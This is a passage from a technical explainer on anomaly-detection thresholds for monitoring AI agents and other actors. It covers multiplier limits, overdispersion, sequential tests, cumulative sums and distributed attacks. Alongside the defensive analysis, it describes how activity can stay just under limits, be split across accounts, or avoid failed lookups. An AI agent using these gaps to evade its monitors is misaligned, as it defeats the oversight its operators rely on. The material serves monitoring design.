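where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that marks percentile p on a standard bell curve. For the 99th percentile it is 2.33. The detector recalculated its limit eight times as new traffic arrived. The scores ranged from 50 to 230, but the limit stayed between 120 and 122. A fitted curve gives an answer even for percentiles beyond anything in the data, though out there the answer depends heavily on which curve the designer picked.

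Some detectors instead turn each event into a probability and raise an alarm when it is below a limit β. If the model behind the probabilities is right, the rate of false alarms is at most β times the rate of events, so the team can calculate β from the number of alarms it can handle. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) tested this on nearly 2,500 detectors. Limits of 0.02 and 0.003 produced about 50 and 14 alarms a minute. A limit of about 0.0002, calculated in advance, cut this to roughly one alarm every two minutes, and a limit that adjusted itself to the flow of data cut it slightly further, to 0.43 a minute. The self-adjusting limit caught a smaller share of the attack events and had lower precision, but it still produced nearly 50 alarms when the attack began.

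### Why one multiplier means different things

To see how often harmless activity reaches three times its baseline, it helps to start with the simplest model. If actions occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number in a window follows the Poisson distribution. "Independently" means that one action makes another neither more nor less likely. With an average of λ actions per window, the probability of exactly n is

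P(X = n) = e^(−λ) · λⁿ / n!.

If an agent averages 2 calls an hour, the chance of 6 or more in a given hour is about 1.7%, so it will reach three times its baseline by chance about once every 60 hours. If it averages 20 calls an hour, the chance of 60 or more is about 4 in 10 trillion, or about once in 270 million years.

The difference arises because the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. At a mean of 2, the standard deviation is 1.4, or 71% of the mean. At a mean of 20, it is 4.5, or 22%. Busy actors therefore vary less relative to their baselines, so a tripled count is far more unusual for them.

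If a team sets every actor's alarm threshold at the same multiple of its baseline, the quietest actors will trigger frequent false alarms and the busiest will have much more room than they need. The multiple should shrink as the baseline grows. Under the Poisson model, if harmless activity is to reach the threshold in at most one hour in a thousand, an actor with a baseline of 2 calls an hour needs a threshold of 9, which is 4.5 times the baseline. At a baseline of 20 the threshold is 36, or 1.8 times the baseline, and at a baseline of 200 it is only about 1.2 times.

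*Monitoring communication outbreaks among an unknown team of actors in dynamic networks* (2016) calculated a different alarm limit for each baseline average. It simulated harmless communication with average counts from 0.01 to 1 and, for each average, searched for the limit that would produce about one false alarm per 100 time steps. It then fitted a formula to the results to give the limit for any average in that range. For one of its two detectors, the formula kept the average time to a false alarm between 85 and 115 steps.

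### When actions come in bunches

An agent's calls are rarely independent. In the ten-minute log in the previous section, each customer led to five calls. If customers arrive independently and each leads to exactly five calls, the variance of the hourly count (the square of its standard deviation) is five times the mean, whereas in a Poisson count the two are equal. With 11 calls per customer, the variance would be 11 times the mean.

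Counts are *overdispersed* when they vary more from window to window than counts of independent random events would. Bunching causes this, and so does an average rate that changes from hour to hour. For example, the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded averaged 101 tool calls. A Poisson distribution with that average would put about one session in a hundred above 125 calls, but one in a hundred actually had 1,438 or more.

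The negative binomial distribution is a common model for overdispersed counts. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where a smaller k means more variation. If μ is 20 calls an hour and k is 2, the variance is 20 + 400/2 = 220, and the standard deviation is about 15, compared with 4.5 under a Poisson distribution. An agent with this pattern makes 60 or more calls in about 2% of its hours, or once every two days, while a Poisson agent with the same average would do so once in 270 million years.

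The next table shows the chance of reaching three times the baseline under both models, with k = 2 throughout.

| Baseline per hour | Limit at three times the baseline | Chance per hour, Poisson | Chance per hour, overdispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.02% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 1 in 4 million | 2.5% |
| 20 | 60 | 4 in 10 trillion | 2.1% |

In the right-hand column, the chance falls slowly as the baseline grows and levels off at about 1.7%. When an actor's variation grows in proportion to its average, a multiplier means roughly the same thing for busy actors as for very busy ones, but activity at three times the baseline is then quite ordinary.

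Denning's rule handles the difference better because it measures the spread. At a mean of 20, a limit four standard deviations above the mean is about 38 calls in the Poisson case and about 79 in the overdispersed one. The 45 calls at the start of this section would therefore raise an alarm only in the Poisson case. Harmless hours exceed the limit about 0.02% of the time in the Poisson case and about 0.4% in the overdispersed one. Both rates are well within Chebyshev's bound of 6.25% but well above the 0.003% that the bell curve predicts.

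If a team assumes the calls are Poisson and sets the limit at 38, but they are overdispersed as above, the agent will exceed the limit in 12% of its hours, or nearly three times a day. Raising the limit to 79 prevents most of these alarms, but it also lets a thief add 59 calls to an average hour unnoticed, instead of 17. A team can check which model fits by dividing the variance of past counts by their mean. The ratio is close to 1 for Poisson counts and 11 in the overdispersed example.

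A detector can remove part of the variation by counting a different unit. If every customer leads to 11 calls, counting customers instead of calls makes the count Poisson again.

### Minimum counts, severity steps and sensitive actions

Security teams usually patch a multiplier threshold instead of replacing it. The most common patch is a minimum count c, below which the detector never raises an alarm:

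x ≥ max(c, m · b).

Under the Poisson model, requiring at least 10 calls an hour for an alarm cuts chance alarms for the agent that averages 2 calls an hour from one every 60 hours to about one every 21,500 hours, or two and a half years. This minimum would also have suppressed the CloudTrail alarm in the previous section, where three calls were 6,800 times the baseline.

A minimum count is essential when the baseline is zero, as it was for the rare deletions in the previous section. Microsoft gives the example of a device with 66 failed logins in 24 hours and none in the previous 21 days. However, a minimum also lets every normally quiet actor do more than usual without triggering the alarm. With a minimum of 10 calls an hour, the agent that usually makes 48 calls a day could make 9 every hour, or 216 a day.

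Egnyte's alarm threshold for files that a user opens or downloads combines a minimum with a multiplier. If its model predicts 15 files for a user and the minimum is 20, opening 18 files raises no alarm. But by default, Egnyte ignores the minimum if any of the files contains sensitive content. This exception is sensible because the minimum is meant to prevent alarms over small numbers of files, and stealing even a few medical records can be serious.

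Severity steps rank alarms after the detector raises them. Microsoft describes a setup for its insider-risk product in which 10 events a day are low severity, 20 are medium and 30 are high. Other detectors apply the steps to the ratio of the count to the baseline, so again a small increase by a quiet agent can outrank a much larger one by a busy agent. With steps at three, six and nine times the baseline, an agent that goes from 1 call an hour to 10 reaches the top step, while an agent that goes from 1,000 to 2,900 raises no alarm, despite making 1,900 extra calls.

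Sensitive actions can have their own limits. A company might allow three times the usual number of order look-ups but only one and a half times the usual number of customer exports. The lower multiplier works for sensitive actions that are also frequent. But an agent that averages 2 exports an hour will reach 3 by chance in about 32% of hours, so almost all the alarms from a low multiplier on a rare action will be false. A fixed limit based on how many exports the job needs would be more useful.

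Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes giving certain data more weight instead of lowering the multiplier. A company can mark a confidential project's document site as a priority. Anything a user does there then adds more to their risk score, which makes an alarm more likely and more severe.

A team can also require the count to stay high for some time. In New Relic's alerts, for example, a spike doesn't raise an alarm if it ends before the duration the customer has set. If the counts in harmless hours were independent, requiring two high hours in a row would reduce the 2.1% in the table above to about 0.04%. Harmless bursts often last more than an hour, so the real improvement is smaller. The delay also helps anyone who works fast, since the script that copies a 50,000-item catalogue in eight minutes would finish long before the second hour.

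### Published defaults

The values that products use in practice vary widely. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* describes a detector for AI agents that raises an alarm when the current hour's tool calls exceed three times the rolling hourly average. The severity is medium at first, high from six times the average and critical above nine. Aegis' *Anomaly Detection*, for another agent-monitoring tool, has a default of five times the average rate for each type of action, and also flags more than 10 actions within 60 seconds. A different project with almost the same name, described in AEGIS's *ATM-1 Mitigations & Defense Strategies*, escalates a case when requests per hour exceed ten times a 30-day baseline. Egnyte offers its customers a choice of 1.5, 4.5 and 15 times the predicted number of files. (It labels these settings "Low", "Medium" and "High" sensitivity, although "Low" raises the most alarms.)

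NabaOS, Aegis and Egnyte publish no reason for these multipliers. NabaOS does explain its 24-hour learning period, during which the detector raises no alarms. An agent that checks email at 7 a.m., follows share prices during market hours and writes a digest at 6 p.m. needs a full day to show its pattern. The same reasoning would equally justify a week, since an agent that starts on a Saturday won't see market hours until Monday.

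The multiplier can also flag routine work, as the same example shows. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls at 7 a.m., 30 at 6 p.m. and none at any other hour. If the rolling average includes the idle hours, it is 2.5 calls an hour, and each routine run is 12 times the average. NabaOS would class both runs as critical, the level at which it halts the agent. Separate baselines for different hours, as in the previous section, would prevent this.

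NabaOS gives the example of an agent that averages 5 calls an hour and makes 18 in one hour, which is 3.6 times the average and triggers a medium alarm. If the agent's calls follow a Poisson distribution, they will exceed the limit of 15 by chance in about one hour out of 14,500, so the alarm is worth investigating. If the calls are overdispersed with k = 2, this will happen in one hour out of 39, so the alarm is probably noise. The detector can't distinguish these cases because it only compares the count with the average.

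Aegis's limit of 10 actions in 60 seconds also looks low for agents that work on their own. The agents Zheng and colleagues studied typically made about seven requests a minute when working this way. An agent that works a little faster, or makes two tool calls per request, would exceed the limit while doing its job.

Large providers publish less about their thresholds. According to Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*, the product has an initial learning period of seven days, then compares each session with activity over the past month. It looks for unusual numbers of actions such as downloads, deletions and administrative changes, but Microsoft doesn't state what multiple of the baseline triggers an alert. Keeping the limit secret makes it harder for someone to stay just below it, but also prevents customers from working out in advance what the detector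 will miss.

Even a large company's defaults can be bad. Microsoft announced in its *Cloud Discovery anomaly detection policy* that it would retire one of its anomaly alerts by July 2024 because of a high rate of false alarms, and said the alert had not been contributing effectively to customers' security. A team with no data of its own can reasonably start with a default, but the default isn't evidence that a particular multiplier catches thieves.

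### Testing a threshold

The easiest test is to replay old logs. A team with eight weeks of logs can use the first four to calculate baselines and choose a limit, then run the detector over the other four as if they were happening live, updating each baseline with earlier windows only. If the team chooses and tests the limit on the same weeks, the result will overstate how well the detector works, because the limit has already been fitted to those weeks.

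If an agent raises no alarms in a 672-hour replay, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.45% of hours, or one alarm every nine days (with 95% confidence, if the hours are independent). Pooling data from similar agents narrows this range.

The old logs probably contain no known thefts, so the team has to add simulated ones. It could insert the 500 catalogue calls from the first section into a randomly chosen hour, repeat this for many hours, and record how often the detector raises an alarm. Repeating the test with 100 calls and with 50 shows roughly how small a theft has to be to go undetected at each candidate limit.

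Microsoft says its insider-risk product recommends limits based on the previous ten days of activity and shows how many users would have exceeded any limit the customer tries. In Microsoft's example, about 22 users had shared at least 50 files outside the organisation on at least one of the ten days. A team can see from this count how many people it would have to look into, but not whether any of them had done anything wrong.

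The next step is a silent run, in which the new limit is applied to live data but nobody acts on its alarms. Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring service, has a mode for this called Flighting. Microsoft says customers can't edit a built-in rule, but can copy it and change the copy's threshold. The copy runs in Flighting mode while the original stays in production, and the customer compares their results. If the customer then promotes the copy to production, the original automatically moves to Flighting so the comparison can continue. Microsoft calls anomalies "notoriously noisy" and says they typically take a lot of tedious tuning.

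A silent run reveals problems that a replay can't, such as a log that arrives three hours late or a new agent missing from the old data. It is still a poor test of detection, because real thefts are rare and the trial may last only a few weeks. Staging a theft from a test account partly makes up for this.

The team then adjusts the threshold based on how many alarms it produces. Microsoft's *Best practices for managing your alert volume in insider risk management* recommends lowering thresholds or watching more types of activity when there are too few alarms. When there are too many, it suggests using the recommended limits and choosing more carefully which users and content to monitor. It also describes a setting that lets analysts change a threshold while reviewing an alarm. But an analyst who raises a limit to get rid of one alarm can't see from that alarm what else the new limit will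 let through. Before a higher limit goes live, the team should test it against the staged thefts again, along with any real ones that the old limit caught.

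## Deciding after each action instead of at the end of a window

Suppose an agent looks up four internal servers and none of them exists. Four lookups in an hour is far below most limits, but four wrong guesses in a row suggest that the agent doesn't know the system. A sequential test uses this evidence by keeping a running score for each actor and updating it after every action. The test stops when the score is high enough to raise an alarm or low enough to clear the actor. The statistician Abraham Wald described the method in a 1947 book.

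### The running score and its two limits

The score starts at 1. After each action, the detector multiplies it by how much likelier that action is from a harmful actor than from a harmless one. After n actions with outcomes y₁ to yₙ, the score is the likelihood ratio

Λ = [P(y₁ | harmful) / P(y₁ | harmless)] × … × [P(yₙ | harmful) / P(yₙ | harmless)].

The detector raises an alarm if Λ reaches an upper limit A, clears the actor if Λ falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise waits for the next action.

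The limits follow from two error rates that the security team chooses. Let α be the probability of a false alarm that the team will tolerate for a harmless actor, and β the probability with which it wants to catch a harmful one. Wald's limits are

A = β/α and B = (1 − β)/(1 − α).

With α = 1% and β = 99%, A is 99 and B is 1/99.

The upper limit works because every sequence of actions that ends in an alarm is at least A times as likely from a harmful actor as from a harmless one. Adding up all such sequences gives

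P(alarm | harmful) ≥ A · P(alarm | harmless).

The left side can't exceed 1, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/A. For A = 99 that is 1.01%, slightly above the 1% the team asked for. By the same reasoning, the probability of clearing a harmful actor is at most B.

The limits are the same whatever the detector observes, but a decision takes longer when the models of harmful and harmless behaviour are similar, because the score then moves slowly. *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses the method to test whether AI agents still pass their trials, cites a theorem by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz on the method's efficiency. If the actor follows one of the two models, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

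### Threshold Random Walk

A port scan searches for vulnerable machines by trying many network addresses. Whoever runs the scan usually doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most attempts fail. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) introduced a sequential test based on these failures, called Threshold Random Walk. The test scores only a machine's first attempt at each address, because a second attempt at a dead address will probably fail too and adds little evidence.

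The test assumes that harmless machines succeed in 80% of these attempts and scanners in 20%. A failure is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely from a scanner, so it multiplies the score by 4, and a success divides the score by 4. Four failures in a row take the score from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256, which passes the limit of 99. The detector therefore flags a machine once its failures outnumber its successes by four, and clears it once its successes lead by four. Almost no harmless machines in the data tried a dead address, but Jung and colleagues assumed 80% to avoid flagging web crawlers and proxies, which sometimes follow outdated links.

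They developed the test on six days of traffic records and evaluated it on two more days, one from each of two research laboratories. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had 131,836 addresses, 4.4% of them active, and 190,928 outside machines contacted it that day. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) had 512 addresses, 42% of them active, and 29,528 outside machines contacted it.

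Bro and Snort, the two detectors used for comparison, counted addresses. Bro raised an alarm after a machine had tried 20 different addresses, though for several common services it counted only failed attempts. Snort raised an alarm when a machine contacted 5 different addresses within 60 seconds.

| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley: share of scanners caught | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
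| Berkeley: precision | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Berkeley: average addresses tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| ICSI: share of scanners caught | 99.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| ICSI: precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ICSI: average addresses tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 36.9 | 6.0 |

The share of scanners caught overstates how well Threshold Random Walk works. Nobody had a complete list of the real scanners, so Jung and colleagues added to the known ones any machine that had failed to connect to at least 80% of the addresses it tried. The test looks for those same failures, and they admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The evidence on speed is better. Bro had independently flagged 121 scanners at Berkeley, after an average of 21 addresses each. Threshold Random Walk flagged all of them after an average of 4 addresses and never needed more than 6, while Snort found only 63.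 Snort's rule also misses anyone who scans fewer than five addresses a minute. Threshold Random Walk doesn't use a time window, so the pace of a scan doesn't affect its score.

Wald's approximation predicts an average of 5.4 attempts before an alarm. It assumes that the score lands exactly on the limit, but here the score jumps past it, from 64 to 256, and the exact average under the model is 6.6. Real scanners triggered an alarm after about 4 attempts because they failed nearly every time, more often than the 80% the model assumes.

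At Berkeley, the test flagged 33 of the 2,811 harmless machines that had tried at least four addresses, or 1.2%, which is close to the tolerated 1%. Of the 33, 29 were web crawlers and proxies. At ICSI, it flagged none of 96 such machines. These simulations assumed that the outcome of each attempt was available immediately, whereas a live detector may have to wait for a reply that never comes.

### Scoring how fast an actor reaches new destinations

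A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may take its targets from a list of real addresses. Its connections then succeed, but it still makes them unusually fast. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) scored this speed in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*.

Their model treats the times between contacts with new destinations as random waits, which average 1/λ₀ for a harmless actor and 1/λ₁ for a harmful one, where λ₀ and λ₁ are the two rates. If the waits follow an exponential distribution, as they do under the Poisson model from the previous section, a wait of length x multiplies the score by (λ₁/λ₀) · e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)x). After n new destinations in a total time T, the logarithm of the score is

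ln Λ = n · ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) · T.

Each new destination raises the score, and time lowers it.

Suppose 1 new destination a minute is normal and 5 a minute is harmful. Each new destination adds 1.61 to the log score, and each minute subtracts 4. The alarm limit is 99, which is 4.6 on the log scale. Ten destinations add 16.1, so they cross the limit if the actor reaches them within (16.1 − 4.6)/4, or about 2.9, minutes. An actor that keeps up 3 a minute also triggers an alarm, at its 17th destination. Below about 2.5 a minute, the score loses more each minute than new destinations add.

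A short burst of harmless actions can raise a false alarm in this test. In the customer-support log from earlier, the agent opened one customer's file and then three different orders within 30 seconds. Counting from the customer's file, the log score is 3 × 1.61 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.8. If the customer had asked about two more orders and the agent had read them at the same pace, the score would have passed the limit of 4.6 and raised a false alarm. Lowering α to one in a million raises the limit to 13.8, so a false alarm at this pace would take twelve more orders instead of two.

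Jung, Milito and Paxson used this stricter value because the detector repeats the test so often. They found that ordinary traffic also comes in bursts. In ten-minute records from a company network with at least 652 active machines, the average gap between a harmless machine's new contacts was 39 seconds, but about 40% of the gaps were under a second. The exponential model fitted only these short gaps, with an average of 0.26 seconds. A simpler rule that raised an alarm when the rate over the last seven new contacts exceeded ten a second would have produced 118 false alarms on the same data.

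They then ran the sequential test on an hour of traffic from another company, with 184 machines, 238,407 connections and no infections. The detector re-estimated the normal rate every ten minutes, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of machines so that a few infected ones couldn't distort it. It raised no false alarms when the harmful rate was set at up to five times normal. At higher multiples, a file-sharing program and a busy web browser set off alarms, because each new contact raises the score more, so a shorter burst is enough. A low multiple also catches slower worms, but needs more contacts.

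Both scores are likelihood ratios, so the detector can combine the two tests by multiplying the score for speed by the score for failures. Jung, Milito and Paxson tried this on 137 hours of records covering 4,008 machines at the first company, and 10.5 hours covering 389 machines at a small internet provider. Each set of records contained five machines that the detector was supposed to find.

| | Company: missed / false alarms / average contacts before alarm | Internet provider: missed / false alarms / average contacts before alarm |
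|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0 / 2 / 5.6 | 2 / 3 / 6.4 |
| Failures only | 3 / 21 / 18.5 | 0 / 7 / 10.0 |
| Both | 0 / 3 / 6.9 | 1 / 3 / 5.0 |

The combined test raised one false alarm every 46 hours at the company and one every three and a half hours at the provider. The paper's discussion gives higher rates, 0.07 and 0.57 an hour, which don't match its counts. Ten targets are very few, and two of them were harmless web crawlers that stood in for worms that have a list of real addresses. The researchers also chose the settings by looking at the results on the same data.

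*Behavior-based Worm Detectors Compared*, an independent study by Stafford and Li, was less favourable to the speed test. They simulated worms in traffic from four networks and adjusted six detectors so that each raised two false alarms in the test period. Their failure-based detector came from *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (2004), in which Schechter, Jung and Berger adapted the test to find infected machines inside a network and paired it with a limit on new connections. This detector caught every worm that tried random addresses at one per 20 seconds or faster, while the speed test was reliable only above five addresses a second. But when the worm used a list of only real addresses, the failure-based detector never caught it at any speed, and the speed test did as well as before.

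### Where the models break down

The error rates a team chooses hold only if its model of harmless behaviour is roughly right. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, ran Threshold Random Walk on two weeks of traffic from a university network where people could run any software they liked. With the original success rates of 80% and 20%, it flagged 5,071 machines as scanners. At least 2,383 of these, or 47%, had tried only services that existed at some point in the two weeks. Often a service was unavailable because someone had switched off a laptop. On a second university network, where most users couldn't install software, such mistakes made up less than 1% of the flagged machines.

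To fix this, Alsaleh and van Oorschot had the detector record which services had been active in the past week and ignore failed attempts to reach them. The detector then flagged 3,143 machines, of which 633, or 20%, were known mistakes. They didn't measure whether the change also made it miss more real scanners.

The calculation also requires that one outcome doesn't affect the next. If it does, multiplying the separate ratios counts the same evidence several times. An attacker who already knows a few working servers can also defeat the test by alternating between them and dead addresses. Jung, Paxson and colleagues point out that this pattern moves the score up and down between the same two values forever.

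α also applies to a single test, not to an hour or a day. In the original simulations, the detector stopped watching a machine after clearing it, so an actor that turned harmful later would go unnoticed. The 2008 version starts a new test after each decision. Under the 80% and 20% model, a harmless actor sets off an alarm in one test out of 257, and each test takes an average of 6.6 new addresses. With restarts, that is one false alarm per 1,700 new addresses, so a harmless agent that looks up 100 new objects an hour would raise one about every 17 hours. An actor that turns harmful just before the detector clears it also takes longer to detect. If its score has fallen to 1/64, an alarm requires seven failures in a row instead of four. Cumulative sums, which the next section covers, avoid this delay by not letting the score fall below its starting point.

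Newer methods can work with less precise models. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm for every process that fits a loose description of normal behaviour. Suppose a team knows only that each lookup by a harmless agent has at most a 30% chance of failing, whatever happened before. If the team uses 30% to calculate the score, each failure multiplies the score by 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7, and it takes five failures in a row to raise the alarm instead of four. The false alarm limit then holds even if the outcomes depend on each other, as long as the chance of failure never goes above 30%.

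A team can also set the limit from whole sessions. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for spotting AI agent runs that are going wrong, uses the highest score in each past run to choose a limit that few acceptable runs exceed. This works even when calls within a run depend on each other, because the method treats each run as a unit. *CURA* (2026) tested a running score on agents that operate a computer and measured a false alarm rate of 9.7%, against a tolerated rate of 10%. But both methods raise alarms for runs that fail at their task, and an agent that steals data may complete its task successfully.

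### Failed lookups by AI agents

These scanning experiments all used network connections, so applying their results to an AI agent's failed file or permission lookups is an inference. It is plausible because an agent guessing file names, like a scanner guessing addresses, doesn't know which ones exist. In the earlier example of mapping a network, the agent guessed 300 server names and 60 of them existed, which matches the 20% success rate that Threshold Random Walk assumes for scanners. On average, the test would raise an alarm after about seven guesses, when the agent had found one or two of the 60 servers. A detector at the tool gateway also has an advantage over a network monitor, because the log usually includes the outcome of each call.

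The test's weak point is its assumption that harmless agents fail in 20% of lookups. If they fail in 30%, the probability of a false alarm in one test rises from 0.4% to 3.3%, and at 40% it is 16%. Many failures have nothing to do with what the agent is trying to find. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell calls from everyday use of Claude Code and found that the software between the model and the program caused more than half of the failures. A team would have to measure each tool's failure rate in its own logs before choosing the numbers for the test.

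An agent's failures also tend to come in groups. If someone renames a project folder, every file the agent expects there is missing, so one change can cause four failures. A coding agent looking for a settings file may also try four likely names before it finds the right one. Ignoring files that existed until recently, as Alsaleh and van Oorschot did with services, would help with the renamed folder but not with the settings file. Counting at most one failure per folder would help with both, but it would slow detection of an agent that guesses file names in a single folder.

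A lookup refused for lack of permission should probably count differently from one that fails because the file doesn't exist. Suppose refusals make up 1% of a harmless agent's lookups and 10% of a harmful one's. Each refusal then multiplies the score by 10, and two in a row are enough for an alarm. Whether real agents differ this much is unknown, and an administrator who tightens permissions on a shared folder could cause a run of refusals for everyone.

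Failed lookups can't reveal an agent that doesn't need to guess. Many agents can list a folder before they open anything in it, so someone can use one to map a whole file store without a failed lookup. The agent that copied the customer table in the earlier example had no failed calls either. A test based only on failures would clear it after four successful reads, so the score would also have to include how quickly it reached new customers' records.

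## Activity that is slow, divided or gradually increasing

Suppose an agent usually reads 200 records an hour and its alarm threshold is three times that, or 600. Someone who makes it read 399 extra records every hour never sets off the alarm and copies about 9,600 records a day. At that pace, copying a database of a million records takes about three and a half months.

### Totals over days and months

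Counting by the day helps only if the team also lowers the multiplier. The daily total rises from 4,800 to 14,376, which is still just under three times the baseline. Random variation partly cancels out over a longer window, so the team can set the limit much closer to the baseline.

The next table shows how much closer. It assumes that the hourly counts are overdispersed, with a standard deviation of 142, and that one hour's count doesn't affect the next. Each limit is four standard deviations above the mean.

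| Window | Usual total | Limit | Limit as a multiple of the usual total | Steady extra reading that stays under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | 768 | 3.8 | 568 an hour |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 7,585 | 1.6 | 116 an hour |
| 30 days | 144,000 | 159,255 | 1.1 | 21 an hour |

A team can run all three windows at once. The hourly limit catches a large burst quickly, and the monthly limit holds a thief who copies slowly to about 15,000 extra records a month. At that rate, copying the million-record database would take five and a half years.

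The daily and monthly windows add few chance false alarms because the detector checks them less often. If every window has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the 720 hourly checks in a month produce 0.72 false alarms on average, the 30 daily checks 0.03 and the monthly check 0.001. Legitimate changes in workload are a bigger problem, because one new client could raise an agent's monthly total by 11%. Real work also has busy weeks, so monthly totals vary more than the table assumes, and the team has few past months of data to measure that variation.

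Monthly totals need almost no storage, since 30 daily numbers per actor are enough. Tracking fan-out needs much more, and a month-long list of the objects an actor touched can itself be sensitive. For an agent that answers patients' questions, the list would show whose medical files the agent opened and when.

Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for protecting company data, evaluates users' activity daily and also has a check of this kind, called cumulative exfiltration detection. It compares how much a user has shared or sent out over the past 30 days, across several types of activity, with what is normal in the organisation. Microsoft gives the example of departing employees who take data slowly over several days, so that no single day would typically raise an alert. Combining types of activity also helps detect a user who emails some files and shares others through a website.

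The organisation's norm is a poor comparison for a press officer, who sends files to outsiders all day. Purview can therefore compare users with peers instead, grouping them by the document sites they use, their closeness in the company hierarchy, or the similarity of their job titles. This reduces privacy, because a company that switches the feature on agrees to share its hierarchy and job titles with the compliance portal where analysts work, although Purview replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default.

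Another drawback of a 30-day total is that a single large transfer keeps it high for weeks. In August 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that the cumulative check would stop scoring activity it had already detected, to reduce needless alerts. The first analyst's judgement therefore matters more, because the activity behind a wrongly dismissed alert no longer counts towards the next one.

### The cumulative sum

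A cumulative sum adds up an actor's excess activity without a fixed window. After each hour, the detector updates a running total S:

S = max(0, S + x − b − k).

Here x is the latest count, b is the baseline, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation (unrelated to the k of the negative binomial distribution). The total S rises when x is above b + k and falls when x is below it, but never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a level h.

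With b = 20 and k = 5, if S starts at 0, hourly counts of 22, 31, 28 and 33 give S values of 0, 6, 9 and 17. If an agent's activity rises from 20 calls an hour to a lasting 30, S grows by an average of 5 an hour and reaches an alarm level of 50 after about ten hours. A threshold of three times the baseline would miss this increase because it requires a count of 60, twice the agent's new rate.

Factories also use cumulative sums on their control charts. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the measurements have a mean of 50 for the first seven samples, and the summed deviations from 50 stay close to zero. The mean is higher from the eighth sample onward, and the sum begins to climb noticeably.

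The cumulative sum is closely related to the sequential test in the previous section. If calls follow a Poisson distribution and the test compares a normal rate of 20 an hour with a harmful rate of 30, its log score changes in proportion to x − 24.7, almost the same as the x − 25 used here. Unlike the test's score, the cumulative sum cannot fall below zero, so an actor cannot build up credit through months of quiet behaviour.

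The alarm level depends on how much the counts vary. With Poisson counts averaging 20 an hour, harmless activity would push S to 50 less than once in 100,000 years. With the overdispersed counts from earlier, which have the same average but a standard deviation of 15 instead of 4.5, it would do so about once every two days. A few busy hours close together, or a single hour with 75 calls, would be enough. To cut false alarms to about one a month, the team has to raise the level to roughly 120, and the lasting rise to 30 calls an hour then takes around a day to detect.

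Quality engineers usually state both settings in standard deviations, which partly solves this problem. SigmaXL, a statistics program, defaults to k = 0.5 and h = 5, and its documentation explains that this k suits a rise of one standard deviation. For the Poisson agent, the defaults give an allowance of about 2 calls and an alarm level of 22. For the overdispersed agent, they give about 7 and 74. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes that lowering h from 5 to 4 detects small shifts sooner but raises more false alarms. According to the software company SAS, one way to choose the settings is by the average number of samples before an alarm, which should be high when nothing has changed and low after a shift.

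In the opening example, where the agent reads 599 records an hour instead of 200, a cumulative sum with k = 100 and an alarm level of 1,000 would raise an alarm in the fourth hour. By then the thief would have about 1,600 extra records.

A cumulative sum needs only one stored number per actor, far less than a month of history. The last hour in which S was zero also gives investigators a rough estimate of when the rise began. But the method is no better than a monthly total at distinguishing a theft from a new client. If the agent's work has legitimately grown to 30 calls an hour, S climbs back to the alarm level every ten hours until someone updates the baseline. The method also mostly misses an average rise smaller than k. With k = 5, an agent could make 4 extra calls an hour, or 2,880 a month, without S building up.

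### Activity divided among many accounts

A thief who controls several accounts or agents can divide the work so that none of them does much. Suppose 100 accounts each open an average of 50 customer files a day, with a standard deviation of 36, and ten of them start opening 70 more a day each. Each of the ten has increased by only 1.9 standard deviations, which is too little to justify an alarm.

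Adding up all 100 accounts doesn't help, because the 90 accounts not involved in the theft add variation to the total. The 700 extra files are again only 1.9 standard deviations of that total. If the detector adds up only the ten accounts involved, the same 700 files are 6.1 standard deviations, so the gain depends on finding the right group.

One way to detect activity divided among several accounts is to count actions by object instead of by actor. If ten accounts are all reading from a folder that usually gets 40 reads a day, 700 extra reads stand out, even without evidence that the accounts are connected. This works badly for a table that everyone uses. Counting by owner works if one person runs the agents behind all ten accounts and the log records that person. Otherwise, the team has to look for traits that the accounts share.

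Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, describes a computer that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 in an hour. A limit per address would have caught little. The usernames showed that the attempts were connected, because the machines tried them in order, starting at "aaa", and were almost perfectly synchronised.

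Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, built a detector for such attacks and ran it on eight years of logins at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It first uses a cumulative sum to find periods when failed logins across the whole site are unusually frequent. It then infers which machines took part from each machine's history and how closely its targets resemble those of the other machines.

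The first step counts failures per fixed number of login attempts instead of per hour. Javed and Paxson explain that two failures in four attempts is the same rate as 25 in 50, but two in four could easily happen by chance. They model legitimate users' failures with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of failure varies from one group of attempts to the next. This is another way to allow for overdispersion, and it lets them choose how many false alarms to accept in return for faster detection.

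The detector found dozens of divided attacks, including one that lasted about a month and a half and a few that guessed a password correctly. Javed and Paxson report that a detector that examined each machine separately would have missed all of them. That is partly because they had first removed machines with 20 or more failed logins to one server in an hour and no successful ones. Even so, many attacks remained after they applied this simple limit.

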